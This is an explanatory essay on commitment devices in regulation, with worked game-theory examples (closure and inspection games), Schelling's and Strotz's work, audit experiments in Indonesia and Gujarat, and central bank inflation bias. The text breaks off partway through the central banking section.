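# Commitment devices in regulation and AI governance: how binding promises change what regulators and developers do

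## The commitment problem and what a commitment device does

A commitment device is an arrangement, made in advance, that makes departing from a stated action less attractive or impossible. A saver uses one when they put money in an account that blocks withdrawals until December, and a government uses one when it gives control of interest rates to a central bank it cannot instruct. The idea comes from economics and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Political scientists later used it to explain alliances and nuclear deterrence.

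Commitment devices are needed because people make threats and promises to influence someone else's choice, but have to carry them out after that choice has been made. Myerson (2009) states in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that if a threat or promise is valuable only for this influence, there is no general reason to expect the speaker to carry it out afterward. A regulator that threatens to shut a plant has this problem. So does a company that promises to stop training an AI model if the model turns out to be dangerous, since it makes the promise before it has to give anything up.

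### The closure threat

In a game between a firm and its regulator, the firm moves first and chooses how to run its plant, Safe or Unsafe. If it chooses Safe, the game ends. If it chooses Unsafe, the regulator sees this and then chooses Close or Allow.

| Course of play | Firm's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 3 |
| Unsafe, then Allow | 3 | 1 |
| Unsafe, then Close | 0 | 0 |

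Running unsafely saves the firm money, so it prefers that (3) to running safely (2), and closure leaves it with nothing. The regulator most wants a safe plant. But if the plant is unsafe, the regulator would rather tolerate it (1) than close it and answer for the lost jobs and output (0).

The regulator might announce that it will close any unsafe plant. To see whether the firm should believe this, we can use backward induction, which means starting from the last decision and working back. At the last decision the plant is already unsafe. The regulator gets 1 from Allow and 0 from Close, so it will choose Allow. The firm can predict this, so it expects 2 from Safe and 3 from Unsafe. It chooses Unsafe, which leaves the regulator with 1. Game theorists would call the regulator's threat not credible, because the regulator has no reason to carry it out once the plant is unsafe.

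The regulator has discretion, meaning that it decides case by case what is best at the time. Each decision is correct by the regulator's own standards, and no one in the example is incompetent or corrupt, yet the regulator ends up 2 units worse off than it would be with a safe plant.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The regulator's empty threat can be part of one, because if the firm believes the threat and runs safely, the regulator never has to act on it and neither side gains by changing its plan. In 1965, Reinhard Selten added the requirement that each plan also be sensible at every later stage of the game, including stages that the players never reach. Selten (2018), in a Nobel lecture, calls the resulting concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, the simplest refinement of ordinary equilibrium. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony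 speech* explains that it rules out equilibria that rest on threats a player would have no interest in carrying out. The regulator's threat in the closure game is of this kind, so only the outcome 3, 1 remains.

A commitment device changes the regulator's last decision. Suppose that, before the firm moves, the regulator arranges to lose an amount *k* if it chooses Allow. After Unsafe, Allow is now worth 1 − *k* to the regulator and Close is still worth 0, so the regulator will close for any *k* above 1. The firm foresees that Unsafe would bring it 0, so it chooses Safe and gets 2. The regulator gets 3, its best outcome, and never has to pay the penalty or carry out the closure, because the firm does not choose Unsafe.

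If *k* is below the threshold, the commitment can leave the regulator worse off than having none. With *k* at 0.8, the regulator still does better by choosing Allow than Close, so the firm still runs unsafely, and the regulator's payoff falls from 1 to 0.2.

Closure does not have to be certain to deter the firm. If an unsafe plant faces closure with probability *r*, the firm expects 3(1 − *r*) from running unsafely, which is less than 2 when *r* exceeds one third. Announced inspection rates are based on this kind of calculation.

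### Schelling's problem and Strotz's problem

The American economist Thomas Schelling came to the idea in graduate school. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, but not the book itself, and then spending five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he continually saw the idea at work. He wrote it up after moving to Yale in 1953.

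Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ...". His main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Telling the seller he will go no higher achieves little, because the seller knows this is false. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $16,500, the house would now cost him $21,500, which is more than it is worth to him. His claim that he will go no higher is now true, and he only needs to show the seller the contract to prove it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005) summarized the finding that a party can strengthen its position by openly worsening its own options.

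Schelling included the essay in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* (later edition, Schelling 1980), which separates two moves that the house example combines. An ordinary commitment fixes what someone will do, while a threat fixes how they will respond, so a threat suits the party that moves second. The regulator in the closure game needs a threat, which is a conditional commitment. If it committed to closing the plant whatever the firm did, the firm would have no reason to run safely. For the same reason, a threat usually includes a promise. The threat works only if the firm believes both that an unsafe plant will close and that a safe one will stay open.

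Schelling also argues in the book that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the side making it more than the other side, as long as the other side believes the threat and acts rationally. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had taken roughly the opposite view. If closure in the closure game gives the regulator a loss of 50 instead of zero, the firm's payoffs stay the same and it still chooses Safe, provided that *k* is now above 51. The larger loss does make it harder to find a big enough penalty.

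In the same years another economist, Robert Strotz, was studying the conflict between a person and their own later self. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) opens with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks to be tied up, and tied tighter if he begs for release. Strotz asked whether someone who gives less weight to a satisfaction the further off it is will stick to a plan when nothing unexpected happens. He found that it depends on how that weight declines with delay.

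Suppose a chore takes effort valued at 6 on the day it is done and brings a benefit valued at 10 the next day. A person gives today a weight of 1, tomorrow 0.5 and the day after tomorrow 0.45. The day before the chore, the effort counts as 3 and the benefit as 4.5, so the person plans to do it. On the day, the effort counts as 6 and the benefit as 5, so the person puts it off. If the weights instead shrink by a constant factor, say 0.7 a day, the comparison is 4.2 against 4.9 the day before and 6 against 7 on the day, so the person does the chore as planned. Strotz proved that only this constant-rate pattern guarantees that people will carry out their own plans. Others can either precommit, by closing off options or setting up a penalty for a later lapse, or settle for the best plan their later selves will follow. Strotz used a mild form of precommitment himself by taking his nine-month academic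 salary in twelve instalments, although he could have used the interest he gave up.

Economists call both situations time inconsistency, because the best plan to announce today is no longer the best action when the time comes to act. The causes differ, though. The regulator in the closure game prefers Safe to Allow and Allow to Close throughout, but by the time it must act, the firm has already moved. In Strotz's case, the person's own ranking reverses without anyone else having moved.

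This matters for the design of a device, because one meant to influence other people works only if they know about it. Schelling's buyer gains nothing from a secret bet, whereas the ropes help Odysseus even if nobody outside the ship hears of them. Governments often have both problems at once. A government that ties its monetary policy to a rule may want to convince the people who set wages and prices, and also to restrain whoever holds office before the next election.

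### Warnings, announcements, signals and reputations

A warning is the closest of several things that look like commitments but work differently. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is describing something he would want to do anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is claiming he would do something he would much rather avoid. Schelling reserved the word "threat" for cases like the second. If the regulator's payoff from Allow were −1, perhaps because it expected to be blamed for an accident, it would close unsafe plants without a commitment device. It would only need a way to let the firm know.

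A regulator's announcement does not by itself change any payoff, so Allow is still worth 1 and Close is still worth 0. Schelling argued that moves carry evidence that talk lacks, because a move brings visible losses or risks, or limits later choices. An announcement can become a commitment if breaking it would bring some loss, because that loss changes the payoffs.

Schelling defines a promise as a commitment that the other party can enforce or waive. His example is a privilege of corporations, the right to be sued. Although no company wants a lawsuit, one that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow or sign a contract, because the other party could not hold it to its promises.

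The literature on international crises uses the term "costly signal" for two different things, which Fearon (1997) separated in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. Leaders tie their hands when they create costs that they will suffer later if they back down, such as the anger of voters at home. They sink costs when they incur them at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops. The penalty *k* is a cost of the first kind. A sunk cost would not change the regulator's choice. If the regulator spends an amount *s* on a closure team before the firm moves, then after Unsafe it gets 1 − *s* from Allow and −*s* from Close. Allow is still better by exactly 1, so the threat to close is still not credible.

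Sunk costs can help when the firm does not know what sort of regulator it faces. Suppose strict regulators get −1 from Allow and lenient ones get 1, as before. Convincing the firm that it faces a strict regulator is worth 3 to a strict regulator, which would otherwise have to close the plant and get 0, but only 2 to a lenient one, which would otherwise get 1. An outlay between 2 and 3 makes sense only for a strict regulator, so a firm that sees the money spent can tell that the regulator is strict. The outlay reveals a preference the regulator already had and, unlike *k*, is lost even when the firm complies.

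In Fearon's model, leaders do not bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although doing so raises the risk of war. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilisation combines the two methods, because the state must pay for it whatever happens and it makes fighting more attractive later by improving the odds of winning. Once a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. A regulator could do something similar by preparing to keep a closed plant's essential services running, which costs money now but makes closure less painful. If this lifted the payoff from Close above 1, the threat would be credible without any penalty.

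Finally, reputation can make people keep their word without any special arrangement. Myerson shows this with two games played in a row. In the first, each player can gain 20 by cheating. In the second, the players can settle into a good relationship worth 50 to each or a bad one worth 20. If cheating in the first game leads to the bad relationship in the second, a cheater gains 20 but then loses 30, so players do better by being honest unless they discount the second game by more than a third.

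In a repeated version of the closure game, the regulator meets a new firm every year, and once it has allowed one unsafe plant, every later firm runs unsafely. Closing a plant lowers the regulator's payoff by 1 this year but preserves a gain of 2 in each later year. If the regulator values a payoff next year at a fraction *d* of the same payoff this year, closure is worthwhile whenever *d* is at least one third, which is a fairly low threshold.

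That result depends heavily on what the firms expect. If they all assume that the regulator will give way whatever it did last time, the regulator gains nothing by closing one plant, and that is an equilibrium too. The mechanism also weakens when the regulator expects few similar cases, or when a case is so unusual that nobody would draw lessons from it. In foreign policy, *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) found that domestic audiences care about their country's reputation for resolve, but largely regardless of whether the leader has issued an explicit threat. If so, the threat itself adds little to the political damage from backing down, and it ties the leader's hands less than Fearon's model assumes.

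### What a device needs in order to work

The other party has to be able to see and understand a commitment device. Otherwise, Schelling says, the commitment surrenders flexibility needlessly. The conduct that triggers the device and the response to that conduct must also be observable. In Schelling's example, the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid declared in 1950 that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. He says the plan "suffered from implausibility". The agency had not fixed the base figures, and fixing them would take judgment, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country had received a reward or a penalty.

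He concluded that a threat should leave as little room for judgment as possible and should be tied to overt acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it. The trigger of a conditional commitment is the event or measured threshold that brings it into force. If the trigger is vague, both sides may be tempted to agree, once the threat has failed, that it was never quite met.

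The penalty for breaking the commitment must also exceed the gain from breaking it. In the closure game that means *k* must be above 1, but even then the penalty may not be enough if its collector is willing to waive it. If the plant is unsafe and the regulator closes it, the firm, the regulator and the collector all get nothing. If the collector waives the penalty and the plant stays open, the firm gets 3 and the regulator gets 1, so together they have 4 units from which to pay the collector for the waiver.

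Schelling saw the same weakness in his own house example. The seller could find the third party and offer a modest sum for releasing the buyer from the bet. A contractual penalty, he wrote, usually only transfers money between parties, and it may bind nobody if everyone concerned can meet and renegotiate. He suggested betting with too many people for anyone to gather, or using specialised institutions that depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

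Another approach is to shrink the temptation to back down. A threat to end all foreign aid to a country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would also hurt the donor. A threat to cut a little aid for each small misuse is easier to believe, and after the first few cuts the recipient learns to expect the rest. Similarly, a regulator that can impose escalating fines can make more believable threats than one whose only sanction is closure.

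The theory is weakest on whether the committed action is the right one. Suppose a share *p* of firms will run unsafely whatever the regulator does, through error or because they never heard about the commitment. A bound regulator gets 3 from the firms that run safely and 0 from those that don't, an average of 3(1 − *p*), compared with 1 without the device. The device is worth having as long as *p* is below two thirds, which is a wide margin. That margin narrows quickly when closure can be a disaster. Say one plant turns out to supply the region's hospitals, so that closing it gives the regulator −10. A penalty above 11 would still force the regulator to close it. With a penalty of 2, the regulator would choose Allow and end at −1 instead of −10.

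A moderate penalty works as a rough escape clause, a provision that releases the committed party in stated circumstances. But a firm that knows it is indispensable can count on that release and operate unsafely from the start.

Strotz thought that uncertainty of this kind explained why people do not bind themselves more often. They do not know what they will want or what chances will come up, and they will give something up to keep their options open. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on American security commitments since 1945, goes further and challenges Schelling, arguing that states do not tie their hands, although scholars have long described alliances and small garrisons abroad in those terms. In this account, leaders fear that a binding commitment will drag them into the wrong war, so they make flexible ones. The logic of the closure game still holds, but Reiter's argument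 is a reason to doubt that a government or a company has really given up the ability to back out when it describes its own pledge as binding.

### Where the binding force comes from

Schelling noticed that there is no simple, universal way to commit oneself. People have to use whatever means their laws and institutions offer. These means fall into five groups, and his essay has an example of each.

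| Source of binding force | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Negotiators whose position a statute fixes, when Congress will not meet in time to change it | The legislature amends the statute |
| Money at stake | The house buyer's $5,000 bet | The holder of the bet sells a release |
| Delegation | An insurer that takes a driver's small claim to court to protect its standing in later claims | The principal takes the decision back |
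| Physical or technical limits | A time lock on a bank vault | The owner removes the lock |
| Reputation | A union that makes any retreat visible to the other employers it deals with | The audience does not notice or does not care |

Most real devices mix these. A bet needs a court to enforce it, and the insurer's agent is reliable because of the insurer's reputation. Even law, which seems the firmest of the five, depends on officials, and Myerson objects that relying on the state to enforce promises leaves unexplained what commits those officials to their own roles. He answers that officials enjoy a privileged position as long as other people recognise them as its rightful holders, and that they can lose it by breaking the rules. If he is right, legal commitments ultimately depend on shared expectations, as reputations do. A statute that obliges a regulator to close unsafe plants shifts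 the temptation to back down from the regulator to the legislators, who may come under pressure to repeal it when the first large plant is due to close.

Commitment devices that rely on physical limits depend least on anyone's later goodwill. The extreme case is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which Reiter uses to introduce the subject. A computer sets off the bombs at the signal of an attack, and no human can intervene. This makes the threat perfectly credible, but it also means the machine would act on a false alarm.

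## Announced inspection rates compared with discretionary enforcement

The regulator in the closure game could see whether the plant was safe. Most regulators have to inspect to find out, and an inspection costs money even when it finds no violation. A regulator can therefore be willing to punish violations but reluctant to look for them, especially when most firms seem to be complying.

Game theorists study this problem with the inspection game. A firm decides whether to comply and an inspector decides whether to visit, each without knowing the other's choice.

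| | No inspection | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm 0, inspector 0 | Firm 0, inspector −1 |
| Firm violates | Firm 4, inspector −10 | Firm −6, inspector −4 |

The inspector loses 1 if it visits a compliant firm, 10 if a violation goes uncaught, and 4 if it catches one.

No pair of fixed choices is stable in this game. If the firm always complied, the inspector would stop visiting. The firm would then start to violate, the inspector would resume visits, and the firm would go back to complying. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. Each side's odds must leave the other indifferent between its two options, because a side that preferred one option would always choose it.

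If the inspector visits with probability *q*, the firm expects a payoff of 4(1 − *q*) − 6*q* = 4 − 10*q* from violating and 0 from complying, so it is indifferent when *q* = 0.4. If the firm violates with probability *p*, the inspector expects a payoff of −(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = −1 − 3*p* from visiting and −10*p* from staying away. These are equal when *p* = 1/7. An inspector with discretion therefore visits 40% of the time, the firm violates one time in seven, and the inspector loses 10/7 (about 1.43) on average.

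This can describe real enforcement even if nobody chooses at random. In a large industry, it can mean that one firm in seven violates and the inspector checks 40% of firms.

### Binding the rate

Suppose instead that the inspector can bind itself to a rate before the firm chooses. At 41%, the firm expects 4 − 4.1 = −0.1 from violating, so it complies. The inspector loses only the cost of its visits, which averages 0.41 and can be reduced to almost 0.40. It makes about as many visits as before, so the saving of about 1.03 comes entirely from the firm's compliance. The firm is no worse off, since it expects 0 in both cases.

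Once firms comply, the inspector has a reason to skip visits, because each one costs 1 and finds nothing. A finance ministry looking for savings would have the same reason to cut them. This is a milder form of the time inconsistency in the closure game. If firms expect the visits to lapse, they go back to violating one time in seven.

The inspector has to commit to an inspection rate but keep the dates secret, because a firm that knew them could comply on those days only. This makes the promise hard for a single firm to check. A firm that faces a 41% chance of a visit each year still has about a one in five chance of seeing no inspector for three years, so three years without a visit is weak evidence that the promise has been broken. Someone with the records of 1,000 firms can check the rate much more reliably. They would expect about 410 visits a year, and if the true rate had slipped to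 35% they would find about 350, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

Setting the rate slightly too low is much worse than setting it too high. At 39% the firm expects a small gain from violating, so it always violates, and the inspector loses 7.66. At 50% the inspector loses 0.50. An inspector that is unsure how much firms gain from violating should therefore set the rate well above the minimum it thinks will deter them. Even if it promised to inspect every time, it would lose only 1, which is less than it loses under discretion.

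The idea of letting the inspector move first came from work on arms control. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, assumed that the inspector can announce in advance how likely it is to inspect. The other party cannot do the same, because it has already promised to perform its duty and can hardly announce that it will sometimes break that promise. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, a survey that later appeared in the *Handbook of Game Theory*, call this inspector leadership and argue that it applies naturally to many kinds of inspection.

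In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a schedule of this sort. ARMOR, a program from the University of Southern California, draws random times and places for vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and for dog patrols in the terminals. The program treats the police as the leader and assumes that an attacker will watch the patrols before choosing a target. It gives more weight to more valuable targets, and because a computer makes the draw, officers' habits do not create a pattern an attacker could learn.

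### Larger penalties

Raising the fine, the usual advice to a regulator with a compliance problem, does not change the violation rate in this model. Suppose an inspected violation now costs the firm 16 instead of 6. The firm is indifferent between complying and violating when 4(1 − *q*) equals 16*q*, which gives an inspection rate of 20%. The violation rate stays at one in seven because it depends only on the inspector's payoffs.

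| Firm's payoff from an inspected violation | Inspections under discretion | Violations under discretion | Inspector's loss under discretion | Rate needed under commitment | Inspector's loss under commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 40% | 1 in 7 | 1.43 | just over 40% | 0.40 |
| −16 | 20% | 1 in 7 | 1.43 | just over 20% | 0.20 |

The larger penalty does not help an inspector with discretion. The inspector saves 0.17 on visits to compliant firms and 0.11 on violations it catches, but loses another 0.29 on violations it now misses. With commitment, the inspector keeps the whole benefit of the larger penalty, and deterrence costs half as much as before.

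Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, modeled speeding as a game between drivers and police who choose how much to patrol. He proved that a stiffer penalty does not lastingly reduce speeding in this game, and extended the result to regulated industries. Drivers slow down at first, but the police then patrol less because there are fewer speeders to catch, and drivers speed up again. Rewards for obeying the law fail in the same way. Tsebelis argued that economists were treating the police like the weather, which does not respond to people's plans, and called this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy.

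Anyone who wants fewer violations under discretionary enforcement should therefore change the inspector's payoffs. If each visit cost the inspector 0.5 instead of 1, whether or not the inspector found a violation, the violation rate in the example would fall from one in seven to one in fourteen.

Tsebelis offers little evidence from actual crime. He cites a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which found the research insufficient to confirm that penalties deter crime. That finding is consistent with his theorem, but it could also result from poor studies. For instance, legislators tend to raise penalties when crime rises, which makes the effect of the penalties hard to isolate.

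He also argued that the result survives when a well-organised police force moves first and the public reacts. If the police patrol more than the critical rate, the public stops violating, and the police will then want to cut back. This assumes that they can. If they are bound to the higher rate, they must keep to it, and the violations do not return. His theorem is therefore best read as describing enforcement without commitment, and it shows why regulators who cannot commit may get so little from tougher fines.

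In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), William Bianco objected that the game should be repeated, and Peter Ordeshook objected that two players were too few. In a repeated game, reputation can hold the inspector to its announced rate, as it could in the closure game. An inspector that skips every visit for a year saves 0.40, but if firms then return permanently to the discretionary equilibrium, it loses about 1.03 in each later year. The inspector therefore does better by keeping to the rate if it values next year's payoff at more than about 28% of this year's.

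### When the other side cannot see the commitment clearly

The discussion so far assumes that the firm knows exactly what inspection rate the inspector is bound to. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the other side observes the first move with even slight noise. If he is right, committing to an inspection rate might give the inspector no advantage when firms learn the rate from gossip and a few visits.

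Huck and Müller (1998) tested his reasoning with a game in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. A leader chooses to be tough or soft, and a follower then yields or resists. The payoffs are in German marks.

| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is tough | Leader 4.80, follower 2.40 | Leader 1.60, follower 0.80 |
| Leader is soft | Leader 6.40, follower 3.20 | Leader 3.20, follower 4.80 |

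A follower who sees the leader's choice yields to a tough leader and resists a soft one, so the leader chooses to be tough and gets 4.80 instead of 3.20. If the follower's response were fixed, however, the leader would always get 1.60 more by being soft.

Suppose the follower's report of the leader's choice is wrong 10% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will be tough, it treats any report of softness as a mistake and yields. But a leader who knows this can be soft and collect 6.40, so the follower's certainty was unjustified. The only equilibrium in which neither side randomizes has a soft leader and a resisting follower, and the leader gets 3.20, the same as if it had not moved first. This result does not depend on the size of the error. An inspector could exploit firms in the same way if the firms were so sure of the announced rate that they attributed every year with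 few inspections to chance.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out random choices. If these are allowed, Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium that stays close to the full-commitment outcome when the noise is small. With 10% noise, the leader in the example is tough nine times out of ten. The follower yields to every report of toughness and also to three in eight reports of softness. A report of softness is now equally likely to be true or false, since a tough leader and a false report come together as often as a soft leader and a true one. This leaves the follower indifferent about how to respond, and the leader averages 4.60. At 1% noise the average is 4.78, almost the full 4.80.

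The theory allows both outcomes, so Huck and Müller tested which one people would reach. They ran the game with 120 economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin, 40 at each noise level (none, 1% and 10%). The students played five rounds for money and never met the same opponent twice. In the noisy versions, leaders sealed their choice inside an envelope and drew a numbered chip that determined whether the report on the outside would be true.

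In the first round, 15 of 20 leaders were tough without noise, 13 with 1% noise and only 7 with 10%, so inexperienced players behaved somewhat as Bagwell predicted when the noise was large enough to notice. By the fifth round the numbers were 14, 19 and 14. Another 22 students played ten rounds at 10% noise, and the number of tough leaders rose from 3 of 11 in the first round to 9 of 11 in the last. Followers mostly trusted the report. Across all the noisy games, they resisted a report of toughness in only 16 of 212 cases, and leaders learned to rely on this. Oddly, 1% noise produced more tough play than none, and Huck and Müller suggest that the students without noise understood the game so quickly that they got bored.

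A related difficulty arises when observing the commitment takes effort. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that even a little effort can wipe out the leader's advantage, because a follower who is sure what they will see has no reason to look. The advantage returns if players are not fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, also finds an equilibrium that preserves the full advantage in contests where the follower can spend effort on a more precise signal. Together with the Berlin experiment, these results make Bagwell's objection look more like a warning about how commitments could fail than a prediction that they will. The objection still gives regulators a reason to publish their inspection counts in a form that is easy to check.

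### Announced audits in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested an announced audit rate on real spending in a national Indonesian programme, funded by a World Bank loan, that gave villages money for small projects. The 608 villages in the study, all in East and Central Java, were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its ordinary annual budget, and an elected village team bought the materials and hired the workers.

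Normally a village project had about a 4% chance of an audit by the central government's audit agency. Olken randomly chose 283 villages to be told, after the money was awarded but before construction began, that an audit was certain. He assigned whole subdistricts together so that the news would not alarm villages in the comparison group. The agency confirmed the audit in a letter about two months later. It then audited one village in each chosen subdistrict during construction, mainly to show that the threat was real.

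To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Other staff surveyed local prices and asked workers what they had earned. The team used this information to estimate what each road had actually cost, and counted the gap between that estimate and the village's reported spending as missing money. Since some material always blows away or sinks in, the team also built four short test roads to measure how much is lost without theft.

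In the comparison villages, 27.7% of spending on the main items in the roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in the villages facing an audit. This difference of 8.5 percentage points falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Olken included smaller works built alongside the roads, such as culverts and retaining walls, the difference was 9.1 points and statistically significant. One adjustment for the experiment's design reduces the estimate for roads alone to 4.8 points but barely changes the estimate that includes the smaller works. Olken (2005), the working-paper version of the study, reports that the savings more than justified the cost of the audits.

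The fall in missing money seems to have come from the threat of an audit. The final audits took place only after the engineers had finished measuring, and villages that had already had an early audit did no better than those still waiting for their first. Asking villagers to do the monitoring had much less effect. Olken sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials account for the money, in some villages with anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the total amount missing did not measurably fall.

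Even when an audit was certain, though, almost a fifth of the money disappeared. In the inspection game, every inspection of a violator leads to the penalty, so a rate of 100% would end violations. That was far from true in Java. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts or tenders that nobody had put in writing. These were grounds for suspicion but rarely proof of theft, and prosecutions of village officials were uncommon anyway. The more realistic sanction was embarrassment, since the auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting.

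If an inspection leads to the penalty only with probability *c*, and the firm otherwise keeps its gain of 4, violating is worth 4 − 10*qc*. Deterrence then requires the inspection rate *q* times *c* to exceed 0.4. If half of all inspections of violators lead to a penalty, the inspector has to visit more than 80% of the time. If fewer than 40% lead to a penalty, no inspection rate is high enough. Olken's results fit this pattern. Audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years and had the most to lose from exposure. His estimates imply that only about 6% of the money would go missing in those villages.

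Villages that expected an audit also gave more project jobs to relatives of project officials. The auditors did not examine this hiring, and Olken thinks it may have replaced some of the theft, although the relatives might also have been better or more trustworthy workers.

The experiment changed both the audit rate and what villages knew about it, so it cannot separate their effects. It does show that an announced audit rate, backed by early proof that the auditors would come, can change behaviour even where corruption is common.

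### Random inspections in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gave a less favourable result for fixed rules. Gujarat has strict pollution standards, and its regulator can close a plant, cut off its utilities or make it install equipment. But the regulator has too few qualified staff to visit every plant as often as the rules require, so it has used its own judgment about which to visit.

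For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to increase inspections and remove its choice over where the extra ones went. According to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, the research network that supports such trials, 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants in three districts received extra inspections and the other 479 served as a comparison. Each treated plant was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters. Recently retired staff of the regulator helped carry out the visits. The extra inspections raised the average from about two visits a year to four, according to a preliminary analysis by 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes.

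The treated plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be cited for breaking pollution standards, and 3ie reports that they also received more threats of closure. Yet their compliance improved only slightly, and the working paper by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in their average emissions. The regulator was also no more likely to impose costly penalties on them or to discover extreme polluters, defined in the study as plants emitting at least five times the legal limit.

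Duflo and colleagues propose that the random visits went to the wrong plants. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on these visits than on those the regulator chose itself. To estimate how much this mattered, they built a model of a regulator that receives a rough signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. In the model, half of the plants receive less than one discretionary visit a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may receive ten. Discretionary visits reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

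That factor of three comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model being roughly right. The small effect of the random visits was measured directly in the experiment, so it is more reliable. But those visits were added to the regulator's ordinary inspections, so the estimate of what would happen if a fixed schedule replaced the regulator's judgment altogether comes only from the model.

### How both results can hold

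Olken's audits covered every village in the treated group, so nobody had to decide where to send the auditors. The villages were also building similar roads with similar sums. Knowing which village heads were dishonest would have added little once every project faced an audit. In Gujarat the plants differed enormously, and the regulator had to direct a handful of visits a year to the plants where they would make a difference.

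The inspection game can show what such knowledge is worth. Suppose 100 plants each face a payoff of −6 for an inspected violation. For an uninspected violation, 80 fairly clean plants would gain 0.5 and 20 dirty ones would gain 9. A clean plant complies if the chance of a visit is above about 8%, and a dirty one if it is above 60%. To deter them all, an inspector that cannot tell them apart has to give every plant a 60% chance of a visit, which takes 60 visits, while one that can tell them apart needs about 18. With a budget of 30 visits, a uniform rule would deter every clean plant and none of the dirty ones, and most of the visits would go to clean plants, which need far fewer.

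The inspector in this example could get the benefits of both commitment and targeting without discretion, by binding itself to one inspection rate for clean plants and another for dirty ones. In practice, much of what inspectors know is hard to write into a rule. An outsider could not check afterwards whether an inspector had followed a rule based on a smell, a neighbour's complaint or a memory of how a manager behaved last time. But J-PAL points out that officials with discretion may use it for their own purposes.

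A regulator can reduce this conflict by committing to a total number of visits and a low minimum rate for every plant, and letting inspectors decide where the remaining visits go. This removes much of the temptation to skip visits, because inspectors who have to make them anyway save nothing by avoiding the dirtiest plants. It still relies on inspectors knowing which plants are dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's information was poor even in Gujarat, where its judgment did much better than chance. They estimate that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

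## Central banks: binding rules, delegated power and the cost of rigidity

A regulator that commits itself in advance gives up the chance to act on what it learns later. Economists have studied this problem most closely in central banking. A central bank that promises low inflation will be tempted to break the promise once people rely on it, but a promise it cannot break also prevents it from softening a recession.

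### Why a well-meaning central bank produces too much inflation

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) introduces the problem with the example of a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, it is best to protect them with dams. A government's promise never to build dams is therefore no more credible than the regulator's threat in the closure game, so people build houses anyway and the government then builds the dams. A law against building houses on the plain would prevent this.

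Milton Friedman had already argued for fixed monetary rules because he thought policymakers knew too little about when, and how much, their actions would affect the economy. Kydland and Prescott's argument applies even to a policymaker who understands the economy, looks ahead and wants what the public wants.

Firms and workers agree on wages before they know the inflation rate. If prices rise faster than they expected, wages fall relative to the prices firms charge, and firms hire more. The central bank can therefore raise output by creating surprise inflation. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) adds a fiscal motive, since surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. With US public debt at about $1 trillion in 1981, the paper calculates that each percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion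 to the government.

A version of the model that later became standard has two equations. Output *y*, measured in percentage points above or below its normal level, depends on inflation *π*, the inflation *x* that people expected, and a shock *e* that averages zero:

*y* = *π* − *x* + *e*

The central bank wants to minimise a loss:

*w*(*y* − *k*)² + *π*²

Here *k* is the bank's target for output, no longer the penalty from the closure game, and *w* is the weight the bank puts on hitting that target. The target is above normal output because, as Barro and Gordon explain, taxes and unemployment benefits can leave people working less than would be best for everyone.

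People form their expectations first. Then the shock arrives, and the bank sees it and chooses inflation. Under discretion the bank takes *x* as given and raises inflation until another bit would cost as much as the extra output is worth, which happens at *π* = *w*(*k* − *y*). Substituting for *y* gives:

*π* = *w*(*k* + *x* − *e*)/(1 + *w*)

People can work this out, so they expect inflation to equal the average of that expression. Setting *x* equal to *w*(*k* + *x*)/(1 + *w*) gives *x* = *wk*. Inflation therefore averages *wk*, which economists call the inflation bias. Output equals *e*/(1 + *w*), which averages zero, so the bank creates inflation without raising average output.

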